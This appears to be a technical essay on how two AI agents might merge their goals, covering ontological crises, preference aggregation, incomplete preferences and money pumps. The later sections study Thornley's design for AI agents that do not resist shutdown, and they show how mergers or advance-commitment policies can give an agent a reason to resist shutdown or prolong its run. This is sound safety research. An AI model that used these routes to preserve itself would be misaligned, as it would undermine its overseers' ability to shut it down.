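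According to Dai, people get by because they keep the everyday model and use physics only for particular predictions, so they never have to decide which movements of particles count as pain. He doubts this will keep working once minds can be copied in huge numbers or merge into groups with no clear boundaries.

LessWrong's *ontological crisis* entry gives a believer's loss of faith in God as a clear human example. Dai considers this a mild case at most, because a world of gods, people and matter is not very different from the same world without gods. A's crisis is worse because A has lost the things its goal was about.

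### Four ways to handle "soul"

Suppose the merged agent can afford either a hospital that keeps six patients alive or a computer that runs the minds of ten people whose brains doctors scanned before they died. In A's old model, each of the six patients has a soul, but A never had to say whether a program could have one. The mind translation defines a soul as any running mind with a person's memories and character, while the body translation defines it as the life of a human body. A gives the mind translation a probability of 0.7 and the body translation 0.3.

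| A's response | Hospital, six patients | Computer, ten minds |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the term | 0 | 0 |
| Use the mind translation | 6 | 10 |
| Use the body translation | 6 | 0 |
| Average the two, counting each soul as 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Average the two, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0.72 | 0.7 |
| Rank only where the translations agree | unranked | unranked |

If A drops the term and has no other goal, its score is the same for every outcome, so the merged agent serves only B. Having other goals doesn't fully solve this. Suppose souls made up nine-tenths of A's goal and paperclips the rest. With equal weights in the merger, dropping souls leaves paperclips counting for 0.05 and B's goal for 0.5. If A rescales what is left so that its best outcome scores 1, paperclips count for 0.5, ten times as much as before. A commenter on Dai's post raises an extreme version, in which someone who puts God's displeasure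 above everything else stops believing in God and is left only with concerns that had almost never affected their choices.

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* argues for finding a replacement. Its recommended default is that when X turns out to be composed of Y, we should feel about Y as we felt about X. For example, people who value warmth for its own sake might learn that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Under this default, they would value that motion rather than conclude that heat doesn't exist and that they have nothing left to value. On this view, the claim that heat doesn't exist sounds like a discovery in physics but is partly a decision about values, since it assumes that only the basic ingredients of the universe can be valuable.

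Arbital grants that consistency alone doesn't require a rescue, since someone who has erased every feeling about warmth is as consistent as someone who values moving particles. The argument is meant for people who haven't yet decided, and it rests mainly on the claim that it isn't sensible to end up with a utility function that is zero everywhere. Arbital also suggests asking what you would value if you had grown up knowing the truth.

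Heat is easy to rescue because moving particles do everything heat did, such as melting ice. Rescue is harder when one word covered several things. If people had valued the "heat" of chilli peppers together with the heat of a fireplace, they would have to decide whether both kinds still matter.

Souls are a harder case still. In A's old model, a soul gave a person a lasting character, felt joy and pain, and survived death. In the new model, brains account for the character and the feelings, but nothing survives death. Another commenter on Dai's post says that a concept that refers to nothing real seems far harder to deal with than one that is merely not fundamental. Minds are a good replacement for souls if A valued souls because they could suffer and be happy, but not if it valued them because they were immortal.

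Dai raises the possibility that no acceptable translation exists. Evolution put our world models together piecemeal, so there may be no principled way to translate them, and many people dislike arbitrary moral choices. A commenter replies that the problem has too many solutions rather than too few, since many translations would have the robot collect the same coins in the same houses. Both could be true for A, because many translations give the same results for the patients, but there may be no principled way to choose between them for the scanned minds.

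Another commenter proposes keeping A's old way of seeing the world as an intermediate step. The merged agent would run the process that used to produce A's picture of its surroundings, then apply A's old scores to that picture. This gives the right answer for the hospital, but the answer for the computer depends on how A's old perception happens to react to a machine. The merged agent could also raise the score by filling a ward with convincing dummies.

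Averaging over the translations instead of choosing one still requires a scale for comparing them, as the table shows. A uses the same probabilities in both averages, but the computer wins if each soul counts as 1, and the hospital wins if each translation is scaled to run from 0 to 1. On the 0-to-1 scales, each patient adds 1/6 under the body translation and 1/10 under the mind translation. The probabilities express how likely each translation is to be right, but they don't determine how much a soul matters under one compared with the other. The hospital wins whenever a soul under the body translation counts more than about 1.56 times as much as a soul under the mind translation.

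A can set the scale using a case where the old model and both translations give the same answer. A living patient has one soul in all three, so A can give that patient the same score under each translation. The merged agent then chooses the computer. This is less arbitrary than scaling from 0 to 1, where a patient's value depends on how many patients and programs the merged agent could support. But it assumes that a patient matters equally whichever translation is right, which A might deny.

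If A can't accept any scale, it can rank options only where both translations agree. Both rank eight patients above six and the hospital above nothing. They rank the hospital and the computer differently, so A leaves that pair unranked, and the merger needs a rule for incomplete preferences.

B gains most if A drops the term without rescaling, so A should be wary if B insists that A has lost nothing because souls were never real.

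### When to expect a counterpart

Everyday concepts usually have counterparts in other world models. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they didn't already divide up the world much as adults do. They also cite evidence that neural networks contain structures people can interpret, and that different networks largely converge on similar ones.

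A theorem guarantees that one agent's concept has a counterpart in the other agent's model when the two models make the same predictions and the concept is a natural latent. A natural latent explains why two parts of the world are alike and can be learned from either part alone, as the temperature of a gas can be learned from either of two regions. If both agents use natural latents for the same two parts of the world, each agent's latent determines the other's, so the two latents differ only in name.

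Many pairs of things have no useful natural latent. For example, the heights of a mother and her adult daughter are related, but neither height alone is enough to determine exactly what the two have in common.

Wentworth and Lorell expect natural latents where a system has a slow component and a fast one. If the slow component stays the same over some period while the rest gets thoroughly mixed, we can estimate the slow component from the state at either end. Once we know it, the state at one end gives us no further information about the state at the other. A person's character and moods may be roughly like this. We could learn someone's character from how they behave in March or in September, but we could predict little about their moods in September from their moods in March. So if a soul is whatever gives a person a lasting character, a physical model that explains why people behave consistently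 must contain something that at least approximately determines the soul. This supports the mind translation, but it doesn't help with the soul's survival after death, which makes no difference to behaviour in either month.

The theorem is about information, so even a perfect counterpart doesn't fully settle what A's goal should be. A could know which brain states go with which character and still not know whether to value the brain states. One state of A's old concept may also correspond to many states in B's model, and A may turn out to care about the differences between them.

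When the conditions hold only approximately, the theorem also allows large uncertainty in rare cases, because it limits only A's average uncertainty about the translation, weighted by each case's probability. Suppose the agents expect to meet a scanned mind in one case out of 1,000, and B's model leaves it completely open whether such a mind has a soul. That is 1 bit of uncertainty in those cases, but it adds only 0.001 bits to the average. The translation therefore looks excellent on average, but it would become unreliable if the merged agent started producing millions of scanned minds.

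### Valuing propositions instead of worlds

In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Abram Demski questions the assumption that creates the crisis, which is that a utility function takes a complete physical description of the universe as input. Under this assumption, if an agent cares about beauty, its utility function must be able to detect beauty in a description of quarks. Demski prefers a theory developed by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, with axioms by the mathematician Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns probabilities and utilities to propositions. These propositions can be about quarks, chairs or souls, and the theory does not require complete worlds.

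The utilities only have to fit together. If X and Y can't both be true,

U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

Suppose A values "this patient's soul flourishes" at 10 and its denial at 0. If A thinks successful treatment gives the soul a 0.6 chance of flourishing, "the treatment succeeds" is worth 6. A later learns that half of all successful treatments produce a certain pattern in brain scans, and it thinks the soul has a 0.9 chance of flourishing with the pattern and a 0.3 chance without it. Success with the pattern is then worth 9 and success without it 3, which average to 6 as the formula requires. A has added physical facts to its model without rebuilding its goal.

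The example works because A still believes in souls and has views about how they relate to brains, which serve as a translation map. If A instead becomes nearly sure that souls don't exist, every option is worth close to 0, much as if A had dropped the term.

Demski also wants to allow goals that no program can evaluate from a full history. Suppose an agent gets 10 if it ever presses a button and −10 if it never does. A program that has found no press so far can't rule out a later one, however much of the history it has examined. "B's lineage never dies out" is similar because no finite stretch of history confirms it. Under Demski's approach, the agent needs only a probability that the event will happen, which it updates as time passes.

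In a review of Demski's post, Kosoy agrees that the problem of changing models is real but finds Jeffrey and Bolker's theory neither sufficient nor necessary to solve it. She considers it insufficient because someone must still specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, and how observations change the utilities of those propositions. She is also unconvinced about the button, and gives an example in which a randomly chosen program runs and someone presses the button when it halts. An agent can calculate the probability of any finite sequence of events, but no algorithm can calculate the probability that the button is ever pressed.

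Kosoy thinks the theory is unnecessary because her own theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, addresses the problem and keeps the utility function. An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and judges a policy by its worst expected result across the set. In the physicalist version, the agent has beliefs about which computations the universe runs, and its goal can refer to those computations whatever the physics turns out to be. Kosoy acknowledges a significant drawback, the monotonicity principle, which roughly means that an agent can never regard running an extra computation as bad.

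Merging still takes work under either approach. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) tests Harsanyi's theorem in Jeffrey and Bolker's setting. Both agents and the merged agent must have preferences over the same set of propositions, so A and B would need shared propositions instead of shared outcomes. They must also agree about which propositions have zero probability, because the axioms exclude those propositions from the ranking. If B is certain that there are no souls and A isn't, "this patient's soul flourishes" belongs in A's set but not in B's.

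In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, A also can't measure utility in the usual way, by comparing an outcome with a lottery whose probabilities it chooses. Propositions keep the probabilities the agent actually gives them, because an artificial lottery may be causally impossible. For example, as Broome points out, a coin toss can't determine tomorrow's weather. The theory therefore constrains utilities less, and sometimes doesn't even determine the probabilities uniquely.

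Broome needs two strong assumptions to prove that the merged goal is a sum, and he gives counterexamples to show why. First, each agent's utilities must have no upper or lower limit. Second, each agent must rank every proposition equally with some other proposition to which all the other agents are indifferent. The first assumption rules out setting a common scale by scoring each agent's worst outcome 0 and its best 1. The second could easily fail if A and B compete for one supply of computing power, because most of what is good for A is then bad for B.

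Kosoy's approach might give A and B a common vocabulary, since both could state their goals in terms of which computations run. That would suit B's wish for more copies and A's mind translation, but it would suit the body translation less well because a living body is more than a computation. Neither agent could say that a copy in constant pain is worse than no copy. The agents would also still have to choose the weights.

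### Two agents with half a value each

Adding two goals together can lose something even when both translate perfectly. Suppose people want happiness without boredom. They score a happy, varied future at 100, a happy but boring one at 10, and any unhappy future at 0. They build two AIs, a happiness agent with no concept of boredom and a novelty agent with no concept of happiness. The agents pair their states, as A and B did with their machines, and merge with equal weights.

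| Future | What people wanted | Happiness agent | Novelty agent | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy and varied | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Happy but boring | 10 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Unhappy but varied | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| Unhappy and boring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The merged agent still ranks the best future first, so the error does no harm if it can choose that future. But it may have to choose between an unhappy, varied future for certain and a gamble that gives a 45 per cent chance of the best future and otherwise the worst. It scores the unhappy future 50 and the gamble 45, so it chooses the unhappy future. People would have scored the unhappy future 0 and the gamble 45, and so chosen the gamble.

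Changing the weights doesn't fix this. A weight of 0.1 on happiness gives the happy but boring future its correct score of 10, but raises the unhappy, varied future to 90. With any weights that add up to 1, the scores of these two futures add up to 100, while the people's own scores for them add up to 10. The people value happiness and variety much more together than apart, and adding separate scores for each can't represent that.

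The damage is smaller if each agent's goal includes most of the value. Suppose a good future needs four ingredients, and scores 100 with all four and 0 otherwise. One of five AIs scores futures exactly this way, and each of the others ignores a different ingredient. With equal weights, the merged agent gives 100 to a future with all four ingredients, 20 to one that lacks a single ingredient, and 0 to the rest. It would still choose a guaranteed future with one ingredient missing over a 15 per cent chance of a complete one, but it makes far fewer mistakes than the merger of two agents whose goals each include half the value.

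The happiness agent and the novelty agent each get a fair share of what they want from merging, but the people who built them lose out. Two agents acting on someone else's behalf should therefore ask that person to score the combined outcomes before they merge, instead of adding up their own versions of the goal.

If there is nobody left to ask, each agent can still rescore the finer outcomes after learning the other's concept. The happiness agent may never have considered a happy but boring future, and might now value it at only 10. Its old score of 100 would then have reflected a gap in its model rather than a preference. The merged score for that future would fall from 50 to 5, but the unhappy, varied future would stay at 50 until the novelty agent similarly found that it valued varied futures less when they were unhappy.

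## Merging preferences that leave some options unranked

When A could not accept a common scale for its two translations of "soul", it left the hospital and the computer unranked. An agent can have gaps like this even if all its concepts are sound. Suppose A values its memory and its speed but has no view about how much of one makes up for losing some of the other. In option x, it keeps its memory but runs on a slow machine. In option y, it loses its memory but runs on a fast machine. A does not prefer either option to the other. It would rather have both memory and speed than either x or y, and it would rather have either x or y than a slow machine and no memory.

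### Telling a gap from a tie

If A prefers neither x nor y, it may regard them as equally good or it may have no ranking of them. To find out which, we can improve x slightly to get x⁺, for example by making the slow machine a little faster. A prefers x⁺ to x, so if it regarded x and y as equally good, it would also have to prefer x⁺ to y. If A still has no preference between x⁺ and y, it has left x and y unranked.

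This test can reveal a gap but can't rule one out, because the gap may be smaller than the improvement. If A prefers x⁺ when the machine is 5 per cent faster, x and y may have been tied, or there may have been a narrow gap that a 1 per cent improvement would not have closed. Even a tiny improvement breaks a tie, so the tester has to try smaller and smaller ones.

B also needs to know why A has expressed no preference. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, give two reasons to study incomplete preferences. People may be unable to rank some alternatives, or they may have a full ranking that an observer only partly knows. If A has a full ranking, B can learn more of it before they merge by asking questions or watching A's choices, but if A is unable to rank the options, there is no hidden ranking for B to discover.

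Economists have long doubted that a rational agent must rank everything. *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) quotes von Neumann and Morgenstern's doubts about this requirement, the completeness axiom. It also quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who thought that none of the axioms described real people well, but that only completeness was hard to accept even as an ideal.

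### A set of utility functions

Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, developed a theory that parallels von Neumann and Morgenstern's but drops completeness. Later work represents an agent by a set of utility functions instead of one. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, show that such a set exists for preferences that meet the other standard axioms, under a mild condition on the possible prizes. If 𝒰 is the set, and u(p) is the expected utility of lottery p according to the function u, then

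p is at least as good as q if and only if u(p) ≥ u(q) for every u in 𝒰.

The agent strictly prefers p to q if every function scores p at least as high as q and at least one scores p higher. It leaves p and q unranked if one function scores p higher and another scores q higher. If the preferences are complete, a single function is enough to represent them.

Two functions are enough to describe A's preferences.

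| Outcome | Memory function | Speed function |
|---|---|---|
| x: memory, slow machine | 1 | 0 |
| y: no memory, fast machine | 0 | 1 |
| Memory and fast machine | 1 | 1 |
| No memory, slow machine | 0 | 0 |

If x⁺ adds 0.1 to the speed score of x, it scores 1 on memory and 0.1 on speed. It is still ahead of y on memory and behind on speed, so x⁺ and y remain unranked.

Other sets of functions can represent the same preferences. We can change the unit and zero point of each function, as we can for a single utility function. We can also add any mixture of the two functions, such as 0.3 times the memory function plus 0.7 times the speed function, because a lottery that scores at least as high as another on both functions also scores at least as high on the mixture. From here on, A's set includes all such mixtures.

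Some gaps are narrower than A's. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2019) describes someone who can't rank one unit of fame against one unit of love, but prefers two units of either to one unit of the other. Two functions together represent these preferences, one counting fame twice as much as love and the other counting love twice as much as fame. In A's case, no amount of speed makes up for any loss of memory, because the memory function ignores speed.

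A suitable set is less certain to exist when there are infinitely many outcomes. *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1964), a correction, reports that one of the earlier paper's theorems is false as stated but true if finitely many linear functions define the preferences. McCarthy and colleagues (2021) prove that independence and a standard form of continuity guarantee a set of utilities when the space of options has finitely or countably many dimensions, but not when it has uncountably many. A and B can avoid these difficulties by agreeing on a finite list of outcomes.

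### From one weighted sum to many

Harsanyi's theorem assumes complete preferences. Danan and colleagues generalise it to agents that may have gaps. For two agents, their premises are:

- There are finitely many outcomes, and A, B and the merged agent all have preferences over lotteries on them.
- Each agent's preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and continuity, so a set of utility functions represents them.
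- If A and B both find one lottery at least as good as another, so does the merged agent.
- The sets satisfy a technical condition, which A and B can always meet if a finite list of functions describes each agent's preferences.

It follows that every function W in the merged agent's set has the form

W = w_A·u_A + w_B·u_B + b,

where u_A comes from A's set, u_B comes from B's set, and the weights are not negative. The merged agent therefore has a set of weighted sums instead of a single sum, and finds one lottery at least as good as another only if it scores at least as high on all of them.

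By the third premise, W can't fall when we swap one lottery for another that scores at least as high on all of A's and B's functions. Because the scores are linear, if W were not a sum of those functions with non-negative weights, plus a constant, we could find a swap that lowered W without lowering any of them. So W must be such a sum. Several of A's functions may appear in it, but since A's set includes their mixtures, we can replace them with one function from the set and a single weight.

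If unanimity applies only when A and B are both indifferent, the merged agent may count one of A's functions positively and another negatively. It could then promote A's memory while trying to slow A down, so A should insist on the stronger condition.

Suppose B relies on services that A provides. B gives a score of 1 to the outcome where A has both memory and speed, 0 to the outcome where A has neither, 0.4 to x, and 0.6 to y. With equal weights, the sums for x and y are as follows.

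| Function from A's set | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | ½·1 + ½·0.4 = 0.7 | ½·0 + ½·0.6 = 0.3 |
| Speed | ½·0 + ½·0.4 = 0.2 | ½·1 + ½·0.6 = 0.8 |

The sums disagree, so the merged agent keeps A's gap, even though B prefers y.

Now suppose B needs only fast answers and has more at stake, so it scores x at 0 and y at 3. With equal weights, the weighted sum using A's memory function is 0.5 for x and 1.5 for y, and the sum using A's speed function is 0 for x and 2 for y, so y wins on both. The memory function puts x ahead by 1, so y wins on both whenever B scores it more than 1 higher than x.

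This threshold depends on how we scale A's functions. If we multiply the memory function by 10, A's preferences stay the same, but the first sum becomes 5 for x and 1.5 for y, and the gap returns. So the agents have to fix a scale for every function in A's set, not just one scale for each agent. A's two functions agree on the best outcome, with both memory and speed, and on the worst, with neither. A natural choice is to score these 1 and 0 under both functions, as in the earlier table. If B's scores then run from 0 to 3, B has three times A's weight.

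The theorem leaves open which sums belong in the merged agent's set. The set could contain only one, in which case the merged agent has complete preferences even though A doesn't. If it contains sums with many different weights, the merged agent may leave some options unranked even if A and B each rank them all, and at the extreme it ranks two options only when A and B agree. The weights may also vary with the functions. In one of Danan and colleagues' examples, the first individual has a weight of ¾ in one sum and ¼ in another, and the two sums use different functions for the second individual. Choosing the weights independently of the functions would not produce that set.

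### Which sums the merged agent should keep

If the merged agent in the first example keeps only the sum with A's memory function, it chooses x, which scores 0.7, over y, which scores 0.3. This meets the unanimity condition, but it overrules B, the only agent with a preference between the two.

Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, propose a principle that rules this out. If no individual finds p at least as good as q, the group must not either. A hasn't ranked x and y, and B prefers y, so neither finds x at least as good as y. The merged agent may prefer y or leave the pair unranked, but may not prefer x.

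They prove that, under this principle, for every pair of functions, one from A's set and one from B's, the merged agent's set must include a weighted sum of the two. The proof assumes that all the functions rank some pair of outcomes the same way, as they do here. So if A and B have a function in common, the merged agent has it too. If they have the same set, and the usual unanimity condition also holds, the merged agent has that set. The usual condition alone would allow two agents with the same gap to merge into one with no gap.

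The principle doesn't guarantee A any influence, because a weight in one of these sums can be zero. In the first example, a merged agent with complete preferences can satisfy the principle only by adopting B's function, which is 0.4 times A's memory function plus 0.6 times A's speed function. Adding some of the memory function to B's function shifts the balance towards memory, and adding some of the speed function shifts it towards speed. A single function can therefore be a sum of both kinds only if nothing is added to B's function.

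In their 2019 paper, McCarthy and colleagues obtain a result closer to Harsanyi's by replacing a set of utility functions with a single utility that has several components. A's utility for x is (1, 0), with memory first and speed second, and its utility for y is (0, 1). One outcome is at least as good as another if it scores at least as high in both components. B's score goes in both components, so its 0.4 for x becomes (0.4, 0.4). Averaging the two agents' utilities gives (0.7, 0.2) for x and (0.3, 0.8) for y, which are the four sums in the table above.

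Their theorem requires independence but not completeness or continuity, so it also covers someone to whom money matters only as a tie-breaker. Under the theorem, a finite group's preferences can be represented by a sum of the individuals' many-component utilities if four conditions hold. Three are versions of Harsanyi's unanimity condition. The fourth is that if one individual can't rank x and y, and everyone else finds x no better than y, then the group doesn't find x at least as good as y.

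This fourth condition preserves A's lack of a ranking whenever B is indifferent. In the first example, B assigns 0.4 both to x and to a lottery that yields y with probability ⅔ and otherwise leaves A with neither memory nor speed. A scores x at (1, 0) and the lottery at (0, ⅔), so it can't rank them. The condition applies in both directions, so the merged agent must leave the pair unranked too. The merged agent therefore can't have complete preferences, and it can no longer satisfy the conditions by adopting B's function.

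A and B need to exchange utilities for this, not just rankings. Arrow's impossibility theorem doesn't apply directly to incomplete rankings, but *Graph Aggregation* (2016) reports a variant by Pini and colleagues that does. If there are at least three options and each individual's ranking has a best or a worst option, only a dictatorship satisfies Arrow's conditions. A has both a best and a worst option, so the result would still apply despite the gap in A's ranking.

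### Keeping the gap, filling it or staying apart

If the merged agent leaves x and y unranked, as A does, it still has to choose when it faces both. It could toss a coin, but B would then expect 0.5 instead of the 0.6 it would get from y, and A doesn't prefer the toss to y. B might therefore suggest letting its own preference settle every pair that the sums leave unranked.

That rule can make the merged agent cycle among options. Suppose it faces three other options, and this time A's memory and speed use resources that B wants. The last two columns use equal weights.

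| Option | A's memory | A's speed | B's score | Sum with memory | Sum with speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| q | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| r | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The sums don't rank p against q or q against r, so the merged agent follows B's preference for p over q and q over r. But r beats p on both sums, so the merged agent also prefers r to p, which makes its preferences circular. It can avoid this by first discarding every option that another option beats on all the sums, then letting B choose from the rest. Here it discards p because r beats it, and B chooses q. If r weren't available, nothing would beat p on both sums, and B would choose p instead of q.

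A could instead fill the gap before merging by choosing a completion, a full ranking that agrees with every preference it already has. It can do this by giving its memory function a weight t and its speed function a weight 1 − t. Both must be positive. With t = 1, for example, A would be indifferent between x and having both memory and speed, although it prefers to have both. In the first example, the merged scores are then

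x: ½·t + 0.2

y: ½·(1 − t) + 0.3.

The merged agent chooses x if t is above 0.6 and y if t is below 0.6, so B has a reason to argue for a low t. In the second example, where B scores y at 3, the merged agent chooses y whatever t is, so A would gain nothing by working out the exact value of t.

Filling the gap is a good idea if A has grounds for a particular t, for instance because it has repeatedly given up speed to protect its memory. Otherwise, A has to pick an arbitrary number, which will affect many later choices. B may also object to the results. Suppose t is ½, and the merged agent must choose between x and a lottery with a 70 per cent chance of y and a 30 per cent chance of neither memory nor speed. B scores x at 0.4 and the lottery at 0.42. The merged agent scores x at 0.45 and the lottery at 0.385, so it chooses x, even though B prefers the lottery and A's original preferences don't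 rank the two.

Declining to merge avoids both problems but gives up whatever the two agents could have gained together. If A would otherwise stay at x, a merger that leads to y is neither better nor worse for A than refusing. B would lose 0.2 if A refused, but B can't persuade A by offering extra speed, since speed doesn't compensate for lost memory on A's memory function. A partial merger gives up less. A keeps control of its own memory and machine, and the merged agent decides everything else. This works only if the rest of the merger doesn't depend on which machine A uses.

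I would leave the options unranked unless A's past choices support a particular ranking. In some cases B's preferences will determine the merged ranking anyway, as in the second example, and A can check for this before it gives up anything.

### Can a trader exploit the gap?

The main argument for filling gaps is that a trader could exploit an agent that has them. Suppose A holds x, and a trader offers y in exchange. A doesn't prefer x, so it may accept. The trader then offers x⁻, which is x with some of the memory missing, in exchange for y. A has no preference between these either, so it may accept again. These trades, which philosophers call a money pump, leave A with something it likes less than x. If A had regarded x and y as equally good, it would have preferred y to x⁻ and refused the second trade.

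This pump is weaker than the one for circular preferences. An agent that prefers p to q, q to r and r to p wants to make every trade and would pay a little each time. A has no reason to make either trade, so the trader depends on A accepting both anyway.

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* describes an agent that would refuse to swap x for y. We can think of each function in A's set as a committee member with a veto. The committee accepts a trade only if no member loses and at least one gains. The member for memory vetoes the swap of x for y, and the member for speed would veto the reverse. Such an agent's trades never leave it with something worse than it started with, but what it ends up with depends on what it had at the start.

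The philosopher Elliott Thornley points out that A could also protect itself by remembering the options it has given up and never choosing anything worse than one of them. It could then swap x for y, but would refuse to swap y for x⁻. Sami Petersen has worked out a more general rule, under which an agent chooses a plan that no other available plan beats and then follows it. He argues that this protects the agent without making it act as though it had filled all its gaps.

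Critics reply that options that are no longer available shouldn't affect what it is rational to choose now. DiGiovanni's defence of the copy that keeps its unit of pleasure relied on a similar idea. Thornley answers that this matters little to an AI designer, because the designer only needs an agent that can make a plan and stick to it.

Wentworth and David Lorell give a different argument for completion in *Why Not Subagents?*, based on missed opportunities rather than losses. A committee whose members each have a veto may block trades that would benefit every member on average. Suppose A will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One would lower its memory function by 0.1 and raise its speed function by 0.5. The other would raise memory by 0.5 and lower speed by 0.1. The committee would veto either offer when it arrived. But if the members agree beforehand to accept whichever offer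 comes, each expects a gain of ½·0.5 − ½·0.1 = 0.2. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that the members have a reason to make such contracts, and that the agent's preferences will tend to become complete as a result.

A doesn't have to fill its gap to get this benefit. Accepting both offers scores higher on both of A's functions than refusing both, so A already prefers that policy. It only has to choose the policy before it learns which offer it will get. A would accept both offers under any completion that counts memory between one-fifth and five times as much as speed, so the contract gives A no reason to choose one of these completions over another.

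As A receives more offers, the gap in its preferences affects its behaviour less. If A can randomise between policies, any policy that can't do better on memory or speed without doing worse on the other also maximises some fixed weighting of the two. An observer who saw A follow such a policy could therefore describe A as having complete preferences over the choices that the policy covers. The same applies to a merged agent that plans all its choices at the start, so the gaps in its preferences may have little effect on its behaviour even if they remain in its goal.

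### A gap that designers want

A designer may want an agent to leave some options unranked. Thornley proposes training AI agents to have preferences only between trajectories of the same length. A trajectory is everything the agent does and encounters until someone shuts it down. Such an agent might prefer a long run with many paperclips to an equally long run with few, but it would have no preference between any long run and any short one.

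Leaving long and short runs unranked is meant to stop agents from resisting shutdown. An agent that prefers a long run has a reason to prevent its shutdown, and an agent that prefers a short run has a reason to cause it. Ranking the two as equally good wouldn't help for long, because any small improvement to one would make the agent prefer it. If the two are unranked, the agent can still lack a preference after such an improvement.

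Thornley says an agent prefers one option to another if it reliably chooses the first, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. To train an agent that lacks preferences between runs of different lengths, he would lower its reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from observing or remembering which lengths it chose before. He and his colleagues report that the method works well for simple learning agents.

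To see what a merger does to the gap, suppose A's goal gives every run a base score v, such as the value of the work A completes. Each function in A's set then adds an offset k to the score of every long run:

u_k(short run) = v(short run)

u_k(long run) = v(long run) + k, for every k from −K to K.

The offset cancels out when A compares two runs of the same length, so all the functions give the same ranking. For a long run and a short one, let d be the long run's base score minus the short run's. With the offset included, the difference is d + k, which ranges from d − K to d + K across the functions. A leaves the two runs unranked if d is between −K and K.

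Let D be B's score for the long run minus its score for the short one. With equal weights, the merged agent's sums put the long run ahead by

½·(d + k + D).

This is positive for every k if d + D is greater than K, and negative for every k if d + D is less than −K. So the merger closes the gap when A's base difference d and B's preference D add up to more than K in either direction. With other weights, the gap closes when d + (w_B/w_A)·D is above K or below −K.

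Suppose K is 1 and d is 0.2, so A has no preference.

| B's preference for the long run (D) | B's weight relative to A's | d + (w_B/w_A)·D | Merged agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | equal | 0.7 | No preference |
| 0.9 | equal | 1.1 | Prefers the long run |
| 0.5 | double | 1.2 | Prefers the long run |

In the last two rows, the merged agent has a reason to resist shutdown, although A had none. This partly supports Dai's remark that an AI built to accept shutdown seemingly could not merge with one that lacked this feature. It also suggests making K larger as a remedy. If A's base scores and B's scores both run from 0 to 1, d and D can't exceed 1, so with equal weights any K above 2 preserves the gap.

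If K has no limit, B can't close the gap at all, as long as A has a fixed positive weight and the merged agent keeps a sum for every k. Unanimity alone doesn't require the merged agent to keep every sum. If it used only the function with k = 0, it would still respect every preference A and B share, and it would rank every long run against every short one. To prevent this, A's designers would have to make keeping the whole set a condition of the merger.

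An unlimited K would also make A nearly useless. Suppose an action adds 0.3 to the base score but lowers the chance of a long run by 0.01. The functions score this change at 0.3 − 0.01·k, which is negative when k is above 30. A therefore prefers to take the action if K is 1, but has no preference if K is unlimited. Most actions slightly affect when an agent is shut down, so an unlimited K would leave A with no preference in almost every choice.

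Thornley avoids this by having his agents ignore how likely each length is. If two lotteries give some chance to the same lengths, the agent compares how well they turn out at each length. These preferences violate the independence axiom. The agent has no preference between a short run for certain and a better long run for certain. But if we mix each of them with the same lottery over short and long runs, both mixtures include both lengths, and the agent may prefer one. All the aggregation theorems above assume independence, so they apply to the simple model with offsets but not to Thornley's full proposal.

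Neither version protects against the kind of contract that Wentworth and Lorell describe. Suppose two situations are equally likely. In one, A could turn a short run worth 0.5 into a long run worth 0.9. In the other, it could turn a long run worth 0.5 into a short run worth 0.9. Once A knows which situation it is in, it has no preference about making the change. But a policy of making both changes leaves the chance of a long run at ½ and raises the base score from 0.5 to 0.9 at each length. If A chooses its policy in advance, it will prefer this one and so prolong its run in the first situation. Designers who want the gap to prevent this would have to stop A from committing to such policies, while still letting it stick to the plans that protect it from money pumps.

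## Checking the merged goal and whether both agents would accept it

Once A and B have fixed their referents, translated their world models and dealt with any gaps, each has a function that can be added to the other's. They still need to work out what the merged agent would do with that sum, and whether either of them would do better by refusing to merge.

### One merger from start to finish

Suppose A and B have 100 units of computing power between them. A has restated "I survive" as a goal about one process, identified by where and when it started. A scores 1 if that process keeps at least 40 units, and 0 otherwise. B has restated "my copies prosper" as a count of the running members of its lineage, each worth a tenth of a point. Each member needs 10 units, so B can score at most 1. Both goals depend only on how the merged agent divides the units, so the possible divisions can serve as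 the shared outcomes.

| Division | Copies of B | A's score | B's score | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets 100 units | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| A gets 50 units | 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| A gets 40 units | 6 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| A gets 30 units | 7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| A gets nothing | 10 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A gains nothing from having more than 40 units, and B can use whatever A doesn't need. The choice is therefore between keeping A on 40 units, which scores (1, 0.6), and giving everything to B, which scores (0, 1). If A's weight is w and B's is 1 − w, the merged agent keeps A when

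w·1 + (1 − w)·0.6 > w·0 + (1 − w)·1.

This simplifies to w > 0.4·(1 − w), so A's weight must exceed 2/7, or about 0.29. With equal weights, the merged agent keeps A.

Now suppose B counts one point per copy instead of a tenth. Its preferences haven't changed, but if the agents give each function a weight of 1, keeping A scores 1 + 6 = 7 and giving everything to B scores 0 + 10 = 10, so the merged agent shuts A down. To prevent this, A would need more than four-fifths of the total weight. An agreement on "equal weights" must therefore also specify the units, for example by scoring each agent's worst outcome 0 and its best 1.

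### Comparing the merger with a refusal

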